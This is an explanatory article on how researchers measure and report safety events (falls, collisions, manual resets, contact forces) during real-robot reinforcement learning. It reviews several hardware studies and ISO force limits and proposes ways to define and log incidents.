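# Measuring and reporting safety during training in real-robot reinforcement learning

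## Why safety during training needs its own measurements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Much of this learning takes place in simulation, where a fall does no physical damage. When the program controls a physical robot, its errors can make the robot topple over, hit a wall, overload a joint or injure someone standing too close. Safety during training concerns the harm that occurs while the robot is still learning, as distinct from the safety of the behaviour it ends up with. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, defines safety as keeping risks within stated limits both during and after training.

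*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged, 1.2-kilogram robot that learns to walk in about an hour. At each time step, the learning program receives as much of the robot's state as the sensors can measure, which here is 24 numbers for the joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation and acceleration, and its heading relative to the goal. The program responds with an action, which sets target positions for eight joints. It then receives a reward, which is larger the further the robot has moved in the desired direction. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards. Finding out what an action is worth requires trying it, so the program has to try some actions that its current policy does not favour, usually by adding randomness. This is called exploration,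 and it causes much of the danger during training.

Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are attempts with a beginning and an end. Between episodes, the robot has to return to a starting state. A simulator does this instantly, but hardware often needs a manual reset, in which a person moves the robot or its objects back into place. (The Open Ant largely avoids resets by walking continuously back and forth inside a circle.) Exploration is partly random, so two runs of the same method can turn out very differently. Researchers therefore repeat the whole run with different random numbers and call each repetition a seed. They usually evaluate the final policy, which is the policy that exists when a run ends.

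### One run, from random actions to a final policy

Lupu and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on the Open Ant robot. One of them, soft actor-critic, starts each run with purely random actions. They cut this phase from the default 5,000 actions to 2,000, which take about four minutes, partly because random actions could damage the robot. They also gave the robot oversized motors and joint limits that prevent its legs from colliding with each other. It can keep walking after rolling onto its back.

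Larger legged robots are more easily damaged during training. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a collection of practical experience with real robots, describes how noisy commands cause jerky motions that wear out the motors, and how a robot that has not yet learned to balance falls repeatedly and quickly damages itself. Whether tipping over counts as a safety event, an occurrence the study has defined in advance as unsafe, therefore depends on the robot.

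Once the policy begins to produce purposeful movement, the robot covers more ground and encounters more objects. The Open Ant tangled itself in its own power and data cables, so the experimenter paused the run, freed it and put it back in the circle. In another incident, a leg broke during a run, and the team repaired it within ten minutes and continued. Robots with arms and wheels can hit more things. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot agent learns by writing and correcting its own programs instead of adjusting a policy. During this work, a robot turning on the spot swung its base into a cabinet, a badly planned lift overloaded a wrist and stopped the robot, and another robot's elbow struck a camera.

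People and automatic monitors can step in at any stage. An emergency stop halts the robot when someone presses a button or a monitor detects a problem such as too much torque. In an intervention, a person or an automatic controller takes over control from the learning policy. Interventions do not always indicate danger. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) instructed human operators to intervene in ways that would make learning efficient, which sometimes meant leaving a robot that had gone badly astray to explore until the episode timed out.

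The trouble does not always fade steadily as the robot learns, and behaviour that seemed to be gone can return late in training. The Open Ant's performance sometimes collapsed and then recovered, for reasons its designers could not establish. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a worse case on a different system, in which the model deteriorated so quickly after a stretch without successful exploration that recovery became nearly impossible.

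The harm can fall on the robot, its environment and nearby humans, according to the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025). Those humans include the operators, who can be hurt even if the robot never strikes them. *How to Train Your Robot* describes two experiments that stopped when the people doing the resets developed back pain. In one, a person kept returning a hockey puck, and in the other, a person kept carrying a legged robot back from the end of a five-metre workspace. A log of falls and collisions would miss this back pain, and a test of the final policy would not reveal any of the harms described in this subsection.

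### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. It does not represent safety separately. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for every fall, but *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) points out that nobody can check beforehand which penalty corresponds to the required level of safety. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large.

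A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two concerns apart. Besides the reward r, every time step has a cost c, a number that is above zero when the robot breaks a safety constraint (commonly 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise). The designer chooses a cost limit d, the amount of cost allowed per episode. The task is then to find the policy π that

maximises J_r(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

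subject to J_c(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Here T is the last time step of the episode and E is the expected value, the average over very many episodes with the same policy. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among those whose average cost per episode stays within the limit. Many papers also apply a discount, which makes later steps count for less, but the structure of the problem stays the same.

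Neither line refers to training. The condition applies to the policy that solves the problem, and a learning algorithm goes through many other policies before it reaches that one. An algorithm whose first policies exceed the limit tenfold still solves the problem as posed if its last policy falls just below the limit. Ray and colleagues note that the framework characterises acceptable policies but does not by itself describe how to explore within the constraints or how to judge whether an algorithm has done so. In the simulated tasks of *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), two comparison algorithms took roughly 1.5 million training steps to satisfy the constraints. On a robot that takes twenty steps a second, that would be about 21 hours of robot time (time spent executing actions, excluding resets and repairs).

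Violations come early because a program that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings finds out which states are unsafe by entering them. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) therefore calls early violations inevitable and envisages using only the trained policy in the real world. That position is reasonable as long as training stays in a simulator. It also helps explain why many benchmarks, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) observes, compare algorithms by the return and cost of the policy after training. The argument fails on hardware because every training step takes place in the real world.

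Some algorithms aim to respect the limit during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a policy update that in theory always satisfies the constraints, though the practical algorithm only approximates it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still argues that methods based on expected cost generally do not guarantee safety throughout learning. Its alternative has a bound that holds throughout training if the initial policy is safe. If the initial policy is unsafe, the violation only shrinks towards that bound. A policy that starts with random actions cannot be assumed safe, so the bound may not hold throughout its training.

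### Ways of limiting harm while learning

The overview *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, which works without a model of how the robot moves. Researchers who want safety during training have to add something, and four kinds of addition recur in the comparisons that follow.

Penalties and constraints change what the program optimises. Penalties lower the reward after unsafe behaviour, and constraints set a limit on such behaviour. Schoellig and colleagues class the constraints of a constrained Markov decision process as soft because they steer learning over time but do not block any particular action.

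A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the robot nears an unsafe state, for example to steady a walking robot that has begun to tip. It depends on recognising the danger early enough, and the recovery controller can also fail, as *SafeExplorer* (2026) notes about its own design.

An action filter checks each action before the robot executes it and replaces any that would take the robot out of a region considered safe. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026), the hand-designed constraints in such filters are usually too restrictive, so the robot stays safe but has little room to learn.

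Under human supervision, a person watches the robot and can stop it, correct it or take over. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that fatigue, reaction delays and cost limit how long and how widely people can train robots this way.

### Four claims that go by the name of safe learning

When a paper announces that a robot "learned safely", it may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

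The weakest claim about safety during training is that the final policy is safe. Researchers support it with tests after training, which a policy can pass however often the robot fell earlier. Conversely, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* warns that even after safe training, the final policy can act dangerously when it receives observations unlike those in its training. For example, a robot that never fell in the laboratory may fall on a slippery floor if it never trained on one.

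A much more demanding claim is that expected cost stayed within the limit in every training episode. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write this condition as J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every episode n, where π_n is the policy used in that episode. They argue that a robot may perform poorly during training but must stay safe throughout. They prove that their algorithm meets the condition with high probability, under assumptions that include having a cautious fallback policy that is safe from the start.

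The condition still permits safety events. Suppose that each fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and that the limit is 0.1. If the robot falls in one episode out of ten, 500 episodes would produce about 50 falls without breaching the limit. The claim is also hard to verify on hardware, because an expected cost is an average over many episodes with one policy, and a learning robot may change its policy after every episode. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues could estimate the expected cost from batches of 128 trajectories. For their real race car, which had to steer around tyres, they plotted the mean cost at each iteration across five seeds. This plot is useful evidence of whether the car stayed within the limit, but it does not show how often the car hit a tyre.

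The strictest claim is that no safety event occurred in training. Yang and colleagues formulate this as a requirement that the constraint hold at every state the robot visits, under every intermediate policy, without averaging or any permitted amount of violation. They consider this almost impossible without prior knowledge, since the program could then learn about dangerous transitions only by making them. Their method starts from an imprecise model that gives the full set of states each action might lead to. The robot may take an action only if all of those states are safe and each still offers a permissible next action. New data narrow the sets, which expands the region the robot can explore. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead derive a high-probability guarantee of safety throughout learning, and they test their algorithm in simulation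 and on hardware.

A safety guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. A report that nothing happened describes only particular runs, and a short run can avoid incidents by luck. Such a report also depends on which violations the study counts. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) presents a method that offers the learning program only actions constructed to be safe. Small constraint violations still occurred in the simulated tests, because a digital controller acts at intervals rather than continuously. Such a run might count as free of safety events if the study allowed a tolerance of a few millimetres, but not if it allowed none.

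A study on a real robot can often justify only the claim that few events occurred. *SafeExplorer* makes this claim about falls in simulation, and adds that hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision and emergency stops remain necessary. To interpret "few", readers need to know the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which the researchers counted events, and the baseline, which is the method or condition they compared against. Ten falls in twenty minutes is a much higher rate than ten in twenty hours, and a robot that barely moves will rarely fall. Totals also may not show how bad the events were. Eckel and colleagues show two simulated paths with similar total cost, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with never more than three in a row.

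Tests after training can support only one of the four claims, the one about the final policy. The other three need records from the training itself. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, which is the cumulative cost divided by the number of training steps, alongside the final policy's return and cost. They insist that such a measure include all of the agent's actual experience, including early actions that would be unacceptable in a finished robot.

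## What studies on real robots have reported

Papers on robots trained directly on hardware almost always state how long the robot trained and how well it performed afterwards, but they report what went wrong during training much less consistently. Seven studies published between 2018 and 2026 show how much this reporting varies. Five trained legged robots, one trained a race car, and one trained a robot arm to play air hockey.

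### Manual resets on the Minitaur, 2018 and 2020

In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained a Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, to walk forwards. To their knowledge, nobody had previously applied reinforcement learning with neural networks to a real four-legged robot without first training it in simulation. Training took about two hours and 160,000 control steps, divided into roughly 400 episodes of at most ten seconds each. In tests of the final policy, the robot recovered from all ten pushes and coped with a slope, wooden blocks and steps in all ten attempts.

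As precautions during training, the team also kept the motors compliant, smoothed the commands for the first 50 episodes, and lowered the reward when the robot leaned sideways or folded its front legs under its body. They say someone had to reset the robot whenever it fell or ran out of space, but they do not report the number of falls or resets, or how many times they repeated the training. They compared their algorithm with others only in simulation, where they used the number of episodes as a rough indicator of how many resets a real robot would need.

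The published figures give a rough minimum for the number of episodes that ended early. If all 400 episodes had lasted the full 500 steps, the robot would have taken 200,000 steps, 40,000 more than it did. Each interrupted episode can account for at most 500 of the missing steps, so at least 80 episodes must have ended early. However, the figures are rounded, and if there were only 360 episodes, the minimum would drop to 40. Some of the interruptions may also have had other causes, since the team often encountered hardware and communication errors.

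Three of the same researchers returned to the problem two years later. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a Minitaur to walk both forwards and backwards. At the start of each episode, a scheduler picked whichever direction led back towards the centre of the training area, so that nobody had to carry the robot back. They also added a safety constraint on how far the body could tilt. At each time step, the program computed

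f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|),

where pitch is the forward or backward tilt and roll is the sideways tilt. The value of f is positive while both angles are within their limits, and the constraint requires its expected value to be at least zero at every time step. The algorithm adds f to the learning objective with a weight that rises automatically when the robot breaks the constraint. The designer therefore does not have to choose a penalty by hand.

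Ha and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground three times, for about an hour and a half each. Two runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. On a soft mattress (5.5 hours) and a doormat with crevices (4.5 hours), they had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times. They attribute the increase largely to the smaller training areas.

The robot could fall many times in a run without a manual reset, because a hand-designed controller stood it up again. The paper does not report how many times the robot fell on hardware, and the number cannot be worked out from the training times. At about 50 steps per second, the 120,000 steps of a flat-ground run take about 40 minutes. The robot may have spent the other 50 minutes standing up, which took more than 12 seconds each time, or the time may have gone to something else.

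Ha and colleagues counted falls in simulation, with five seeds per method. The simulated robot fell about 40 times before their constrained method had trained a successful policy, and over 100 times with the same learning algorithm and no safety term. A fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight led to fewer falls than their method. They acknowledge this but argue that finding the right weight takes many trial runs, which is infeasible on a real robot. The simulation results therefore suggest that the constraint avoids most of the falls without a search for the right penalty, though it does not minimise them.

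The 2020 paper compares its hardware results with those of the 2018 study, in which the robot took two hours to learn one policy. The 2020 robot learned two in an hour and a half. The paper also reports fewer manual resets, but it gives the earlier number as "over a hundred" in one passage and "hundreds" in another, and neither figure appears in the 2018 paper. The teams overlapped, so the 2020 team may well have known the true number, but readers cannot check it. The comparison also combines several changes, because the 2020 robot had the scheduler, the tilt constraint, a rig that kept its cables out of the way, and a policy that updated after every step. The drop in resets is good evidence that the whole system needed less human labour, but it does not show how much the safety constraint contributed.

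### Counting falls with a recovery policy, 2022

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted falls on a real robot, a four-legged Unitree A1 weighing 12.7 kilograms. The learning policy set features of the gait, such as the stepping frequency, and a conventional controller converted these into motor torques. A recovery policy took over whenever the body was too high or too low, tilted by more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast.

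The robot learned three tasks. In 45 minutes of training to walk with less energy, it never fell or needed a manual reset. It also never fell or needed a manual reset in 29 minutes of training on the "catwalk" task, walking with its feet close together. In 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs, it fell fewer than five times. The three training times total 102 minutes, but the abstract reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes. The 45 minutes exclude automatic repositioning and battery changes, which might explain the difference, but the authors do not reconcile the two figures. They also do not say whether they repeated any of the training runs.

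The share of steps under the recovery policy helps to interpret these counts. In the energy-saving task, it fell from 20% to almost zero during training, so the learning policy eventually rarely needed the recovery policy. In the two-leg task, it fell only from about 82.5% to 67.5%. The low number of falls in that task therefore mainly reflects how well the recovery policy worked, since it was in control for most of the training. Unlike the other two tasks, the two-leg task also began with a policy trained in simulation.

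Yang and colleagues did not run most of the baselines on the real robot because, they report, those methods could not complete even the ten attempts needed for one policy update without a fall. This is a reasonable ground for leaving them out, but the paper does not show how often each baseline fell or whether the team observed this on the robot itself. The only hardware comparison is with Recovery RL, an earlier method that learns to predict danger and also switches to a recovery policy. It covers only the data for the first policy update of the catwalk task. The robot did not fall under either method, but the recovery policy had control for 6.8% of the steps with the new method and 75.6% with Recovery RL. The hardware evidence thus favours the new method for interfering less with learning, but it does not show which method leads to fewer falls.

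The better-known result, an average of 48.6% fewer falls than the baselines, comes from simulation and is not an estimate of how many falls the real A1 avoided, because both the robot and the safety mechanism were different. The simulated robot was the 24-kilogram Laikago. Its recovery policy was a trained neural network, which returned control only when a model predicted that the learning policy would keep the robot out of danger for the next ten time steps. On hardware, a conventional controller tuned in simulation took over for one second at a time, without this prediction. When the team removed the prediction in simulation, the average number of falls in the catwalk task rose from 335 to 551, compared with 603 for Recovery RL.

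The simulated tests also included a fourth task, pacing, in which the legs on each side move together. The robot fell in 9.5% of training attempts at pacing, compared with 7.2% for two-leg balance and 2.5% for the catwalk. The hardware results do not include pacing, the task with the highest of these three fall rates.

### Learning to walk in 20 minutes, 2022

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) aimed instead to show that existing algorithms, carefully implemented, could teach an A1 to walk in about 20 minutes without simulation. They trained it four times on foam-covered flat ground to see how much the results varied, and also on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. It learned to walk every time. Their policy set target joint positions directly, so it relied less on a conventional controller than the policy in Yang's study did.

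Smith and colleagues report that an early version of the reward led the robot to dive forwards onto its head, because a fast fall counted as high forward speed when measured from the robot's perspective. They corrected this by measuring speed along the ground, and they also chose a starting posture that led to fewer failures. After ten minutes on flat ground, the robot was taking large steps but could not yet keep its balance. It fell "much less frequently" on the mattress than on flat ground, but the paper does not give the rate of falling on either surface.

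A count would probably have been easy to obtain. The program ended an episode whenever the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, and a learned policy then stood it up again. It also detected when someone lifted the robot to move it, because all four feet lost contact with the ground, and gave zero reward during that time. The authors list the number of times someone redirected the robot among the conditions that could differ between runs, but they report neither this number nor the number of episodes that ended in a tilt. Their learning curves leave out the periods when the robot was off the ground.

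The same paper contains a table comparing nine studies of walking robots, which gives an impression of what researchers considered worth comparing at the time. It lists the robot, the type of action, the amount of data and the hours of training. One column gives the kind of reset, such as "manual" or "learned", but none gives the number of resets or falls. Smith and colleagues did not claim that their robot learned safely, so the omission does not undermine their result, but anyone who wants to use the study as a baseline for a safer method would have to repeat the experiment.

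### Fine-tuning an air hockey player, 2024

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) describes a KUKA arm that learned to hit an air hockey puck into a goal while avoiding collisions with the table. The arm began with a policy trained in simulation and then practised on the real table for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours. A second robot followed a fixed program to put the puck back, a repetitive job that had given a person back pain in an earlier hockey experiment.

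The arm used an action filter called ATACOM, which relies on a model of the robot and a mathematical description of the constraints. Near the edge of the safe region, the filter suppresses the part of an action that would carry the robot across the edge and leaves the part that runs along it. The policy can therefore try random actions without leaving the safe region, if the model is accurate and the robot can react in time.

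Simulated experiments in the same paper show how much depends on this proviso. A simple robot that had to avoid one stationary obstacle never hit it during training, in 25 runs for each setting. Another test used a hand-written policy and ten obstacles that moved up to one and a half times as fast as the robot. The robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of episodes when the filter received the obstacles' exact speed, but in only 24% when the filter treated them as stationary. A separate experiment with a simulated drone measured the proportion of all training episodes that were free of violations, a measure that would also suit hardware studies.

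Later papers cite the air hockey work as evidence that ATACOM can support learning on a real robot. One is *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), who modify the filter so that it no longer restricts actions that lead away from danger. This change speeds up learning, but they tested it only in simulation, so the paper adds no new hardware result.

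### Support from another robot, 2025

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, used a robot arm to hold up a 3.4-kilogram humanoid, ToddlerBot, by four elastic ropes. The humanoid had learned to walk in simulation. It then spent 20 minutes on a treadmill learning to control its speed more precisely. The arm moved with it and gradually lowered it, so that the ropes carried less of its weight. In a second task, the humanoid hung from the arm and learned to swing within 15 minutes.

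This study has the most thorough hardware comparisons of the seven. The team varied how the arm moved, how much support it gave and which part of the policy the robot could adjust. They ran each condition with three seeds and tested every resulting walking policy at the same treadmill speed. With the complete method, the humanoid's body tilted least, and the average vertical force on the arm was about 1 newton, compared with 2.3 to 3.7 newtons in the other conditions. A lower force means the robot depended less on the ropes, so these are useful measures of stability after training.

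The main text does not contain comparable measurements of safety during training. The system detected a failure when the body pitched too far forwards or backwards or when the ropes pulled hard to one side. The arm then lifted the robot and restarted the attempt. Hu and colleagues observe that the robot "frequently falls" early in training if the arm gives it little support from the start, but they do not report how many failures occurred in this or any other condition. Because the ropes catch the robot when it "falls", counts of these failures would show how often it lost its balance, while the damage it suffered would depend mostly on the arm.

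### Cost curves from a race car, 2026

Wendl and colleagues used a more formal method on the race car mentioned earlier, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Training started with a cautious policy from a simulator. At each step, the algorithm added the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the car took the proposed action and then followed the cautious policy. If the total reached the cost limit, the cautious policy took over. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy alone.

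The plot of the car's cost during training shows the mean and standard error across the five seeds, and a mean can hide a bad run. For example, if four runs have a cost of 5 and the fifth has a cost of 20, the mean is 8, which is within a limit of 10 even though the fifth run had twice the permitted cost.

In their simulated experiments, Wendl and colleagues report a stricter measure, the largest cost recorded at any point in training. They compare their algorithm with three others on this measure, and theirs stays within the limit in every task. For the real car, they compare the new policy in the main text only with the cautious one it started from. This comparison supports the claim that the car improved while its average cost stayed within the limit, but it cannot show that another algorithm would have exceeded the limit on the same track.

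### Comparing the records

The table below covers the legged robots and the race car. For the studies from 2025 and 2026, it uses information from the main text but not the appendices.

| Study | Hardware training time | Falls or collisions on hardware | Manual resets on hardware | Hardware runs | Other methods on hardware | Safety measure used only in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | about 2 hours | not reported | not reported | not reported | none | number of episodes, as a proxy for resets |
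| Ha and colleagues | 1.5 hours (flat), 5.5 hours (mattress), 4.5 hours (doormat) | not reported | 0, 0 and 2 (flat); 20 to 30 (mattress and doormat) | 3 (flat); not reported for the others | none; resets, training time and data compared with the 2018 study | falls; exits from the training area |
| Yang and colleagues | 45, 29 and 28 minutes | 0, 0 and fewer than 5 | 0 and 0; not reported for two-leg balance | not reported | Recovery RL, for the first policy update of one task | falls in full training runs, against four baselines |
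| Smith and colleagues | about 20 minutes per run | not reported | not reported | 4 (flat), plus four other surfaces | none | not reported |
| Hu and colleagues | 20 minutes (walking), 15 minutes (swinging) | not reported | not reported | 3 per condition | several variants of the method | not reported |
| Wendl and colleagues | not reported | mean cost plotted; collisions not reported | not reported | 5 | none apart from the starting policy | largest cost during training, against three baselines |

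Of the studies in the table, only Yang and colleagues report the number of falls on hardware, and only Hu and colleagues train several complete alternatives on the same robot. Because no study does both, none can show from hardware data alone that its method leads to fewer falls or collisions than another method. Where the papers claim such a reduction, the evidence comes from simulation.

The studies even measure training time differently. The two hours in the 2018 study include resets and other pauses, since 160,000 steps at 50 per second would take only about 53 minutes. The 45 minutes Yang and colleagues report for their energy-saving task exclude repositioning and battery changes. Event rates calculated from these times would therefore mean different things in each study.

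Some of the gaps could be filled from existing records. If a program ended an episode every time the robot tilted too far, its log may still contain the number of falls, and the researchers could publish it. Even with complete logs, researchers would need new experiments to find out how often a robot would have fallen using a baseline it never ran, or how much of the drop in resets between 2018 and 2020 came from the tilt constraint.

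Missing numbers are also weak evidence about what happened. A paper without a fall count may describe a robot that fell twice or two hundred times, even if it reports zero manual resets, when the robot can stand up by itself. An omission also doesn't show why something was left out. Haarnoja and colleagues and Smith and colleagues were mainly trying to show that a robot could learn quickly, and running a baseline that keeps falling can wreck an expensive machine.

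The most prominent statements can nevertheless be more favourable than the detailed results. Ha and colleagues state in their introduction that their system needs zero manual resets on flat ground, although one of the three runs needed two resets. In the abstract of the 2022 study with the recovery policy, the 48.6% reduction in simulation appears close to the low number of falls on hardware. Both results are accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that the real robot fell half as often as it would have with another method.

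The studies use different criteria for unsafe behaviour. Smith and colleagues ended an episode when the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees, while Yang and colleagues used a cost function that registers a fall only when the body drops below 10 centimetres. A robot that tilted by 35 degrees but recovered before its body dropped that low would fail only the first criterion.

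## Defining a safety event and logging it

Researchers can settle borderline cases, such as a stumble from which the robot recovers, by defining what counts as a safety event before the first training run. They list the possible harms, choose a measurable sign for each, fix a threshold and a sensor, decide when an event begins and ends, and define severity classes. They then save a dated copy of the definition. A team that picks its threshold after seeing the data can unintentionally choose one that makes its method look safer.

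### From harms to measurable signs

A harm is something the researchers want to avoid, such as a cracked gearbox or a bruised hand. Sensors rarely detect harm directly, so researchers have to log a sign that usually accompanies it. The table shows one possible set of rules for a laboratory with a small walking robot and a robot arm. The numbers are invented, and other robots would need different ones.

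| Event | Harm | Example rule | Sensor | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | broken legs or casing | body lower than 10 cm | depth camera | falls that a safety rope catches |
| Collision | damage to the surroundings | any contact that is not on a list of permitted ones | touch-sensitive cover | contact with uncovered parts |
| Excess force or torque | worn gears, overloaded wrist | joint torque above the manufacturer's rating | motor current | peaks between two measurements |
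| Joint limit | strained cables | joint within 2° of its mechanical stop | joint angle sensor | errors after the sensor slips |
| Workspace limit | blows to people or furniture outside the area | any part of the arm outside a marked box | joint angle sensors | objects that the arm throws |
| Near miss | any of the above | a command that the safety software refuses | control program | dangers that the software does not check for |

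A definition of collision needs a list of permitted contacts because a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) injected faults into a simulated robot arm and monitored it for safety violations. The monitor ignored contact between the arm and the table base and normal forces on a gripped block. It counted any other contact as a violent collision if the force exceeded 3,000 newtons. Joy chose this value because ordinary gripping in the simulator produced 2,000 to 2,600 newtons. Such a threshold prevents false alarms, but it does not show what force would damage a real arm.

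A rule also has to specify which object it applies to. Joy's workspace rule registers a violation when a block leaves a box-shaped region. As described, it would not register a violation if the arm reached outside the region while the blocks stayed inside.

### Collision counts from 2020

In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) reported collision counts from training on hardware. They trained a UR3 robot arm to fit metal parts together and defined a collision as a contact force above a maximum in any direction. A collision ended the episode immediately, so each episode could add at most one collision to the count.

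Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues compared two force controllers, with two sessions of 20,000 steps for each. When the arm slid a ring onto a bolt, it averaged 45 collisions per session under one controller and 34 under the other. When it inserted a peg into a pulley, the averages were 26 and 4. The researchers explain that the pulley gave way slightly, which made contact less stiff. The lower counts for the peg may therefore be due as much to the softer mounting as to the policy.

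The paper does not state the maximum force, so readers cannot tell whether the 34 collisions were taps or heavy blows. The published algorithm checks the force once per time step, and the policy acted 20 times a second, so a blow lasting a hundredth of a second could fall between two checks. The team also smoothed the force signal, which can lower a short peak. A force rule should therefore specify the threshold, the sampling rate and the filter.

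In simulation, the same study tested whether lowering the reward after a safety violation reduced collisions. The average count fell for all eight controller variants, from 392 to 183 in the best case and from 457 to 451 in the worst. The paper lists the best case as a difference of −115% because it divides by the smaller number. Dividing by the original count, as is usual, gives a reduction of 53%. The team did not train the real arm without the penalty, so this effect is unconfirmed on hardware.

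The safety software also rejected commands that specified a position the arm could not reach or would have moved a joint too fast, and the arm stayed still for that time step. These rejections are near misses. The paper does not report how many there were, which would have shown how often the policy still depended on the software for safety.

### Limits for contact with people

Researchers can take a threshold for contact between a robot and a person from ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's current safety standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025). Annex M of the standard lists maximum forces and pressures for 29 regions of the body. These limits come from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the documents in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the new standard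 kept the values. The annex is guidance, but the main text refers to it and requires integrators, who set up the robot for its task, to measure contact forces and pressures.

The limits are lower for a trapped body part than for one that can recoil from a brief impact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits for slow, sustained contact largely to a study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. For contacts shorter than half a second, the limits are generally at least twice as high.

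A force limit can also provide a speed limit, which a robot can check before it touches anyone. Zanella and colleagues treat the body tissue as a spring. The energy that goes into compressing it must not exceed the energy stored at the maximum permitted force F:

½ · [m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)] · v² ≤ F² / (2k)

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, k is the stiffness of the tissue, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part in the collision. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

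v_max = (F / √k) · √(1/m_R + 1/m_H).

ISO/TS 15066 estimates m_R as the load the robot carries plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram load has an m_R of 6 kilograms. The specification gives a forearm an effective mass, m_H, of 2 kilograms. With a force limit of 200 newtons and a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, both invented for this example, the highest allowed speed is about 0.82 metres per second. If the forearm is trapped against a table and cannot move away, m_H becomes infinite and the allowed speed drops to 0.41 metres per second. The lower force limit for trapped body parts would reduce it further. A study could count a near miss whenever the arm exceeds the relevant speed with a person within reach.

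The ISO limits do not include thresholds for falls, joint torques or damage to furniture. The standard covers industrial workplaces where the people with access are working adults, so a demonstration for schoolchildren is outside its scope. ISO (2016) says the principles of the earlier specification can be useful for other kinds of robots. A university laboratory can reasonably use the limits as reference values, but its robot is not compliant just because the values logged during training stay below them.

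Contact just below the ISO/TS 15066 limits may still hurt, and contact above them may cause no injury. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain began below the limits, while the most pain participants could bear lay above them. Only a few of the participants who reached that maximum had minor bruises. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits* notes that the specification does not allow sharp shapes on the robot's surface, so a team whose robot holds a screwdriver cannot simply use the listed force.

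Contact is also hard to measure. A wrist sensor does not register a blow from the elbow, and no ordinary robot sensor measures the pressure on someone's skin. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes test methods for measuring contact with dedicated instruments. A team could measure typical impacts with such an instrument before training and then log the robot's speed during training.

### What counts as a fall

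A fall can mean that the torso passed a certain angle, that the body dropped below a certain height, that an episode ended early, or that the robot lay on the floor. Brief stumbles count as falls under an angle threshold, and a deliberate crouch may count as one under a height threshold.

Counting episodes that ended early may include some stopped by a communication error, and it misses cases where the robot falls again while standing up between episodes. Counting the times the robot lay on the floor is closest to the everyday meaning of a fall, but the team still has to decide which parts of the body must touch the ground, such as whether it counts when the robot catches itself on its knees.

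The number of times a robot violates a tilt constraint used in learning can also be higher or lower than the number of times it falls. Under the tilt limits of Ha and colleagues, a robot that leans forward by 16 degrees violates the constraint even if it keeps walking. A robot whose legs fold beneath it can sink to the floor with its body level and never exceed the limit.

### When an event begins and ends

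Most unsafe conditions last for more than one time step, so a monitor that checks 240 times a second would count a half-second contact 120 times. Researchers can avoid this by grouping consecutive unsafe steps into one incident. Joy's monitor opens an incident at the first unsafe step and closes it after 15 consecutive safe steps, or about 0.06 seconds.

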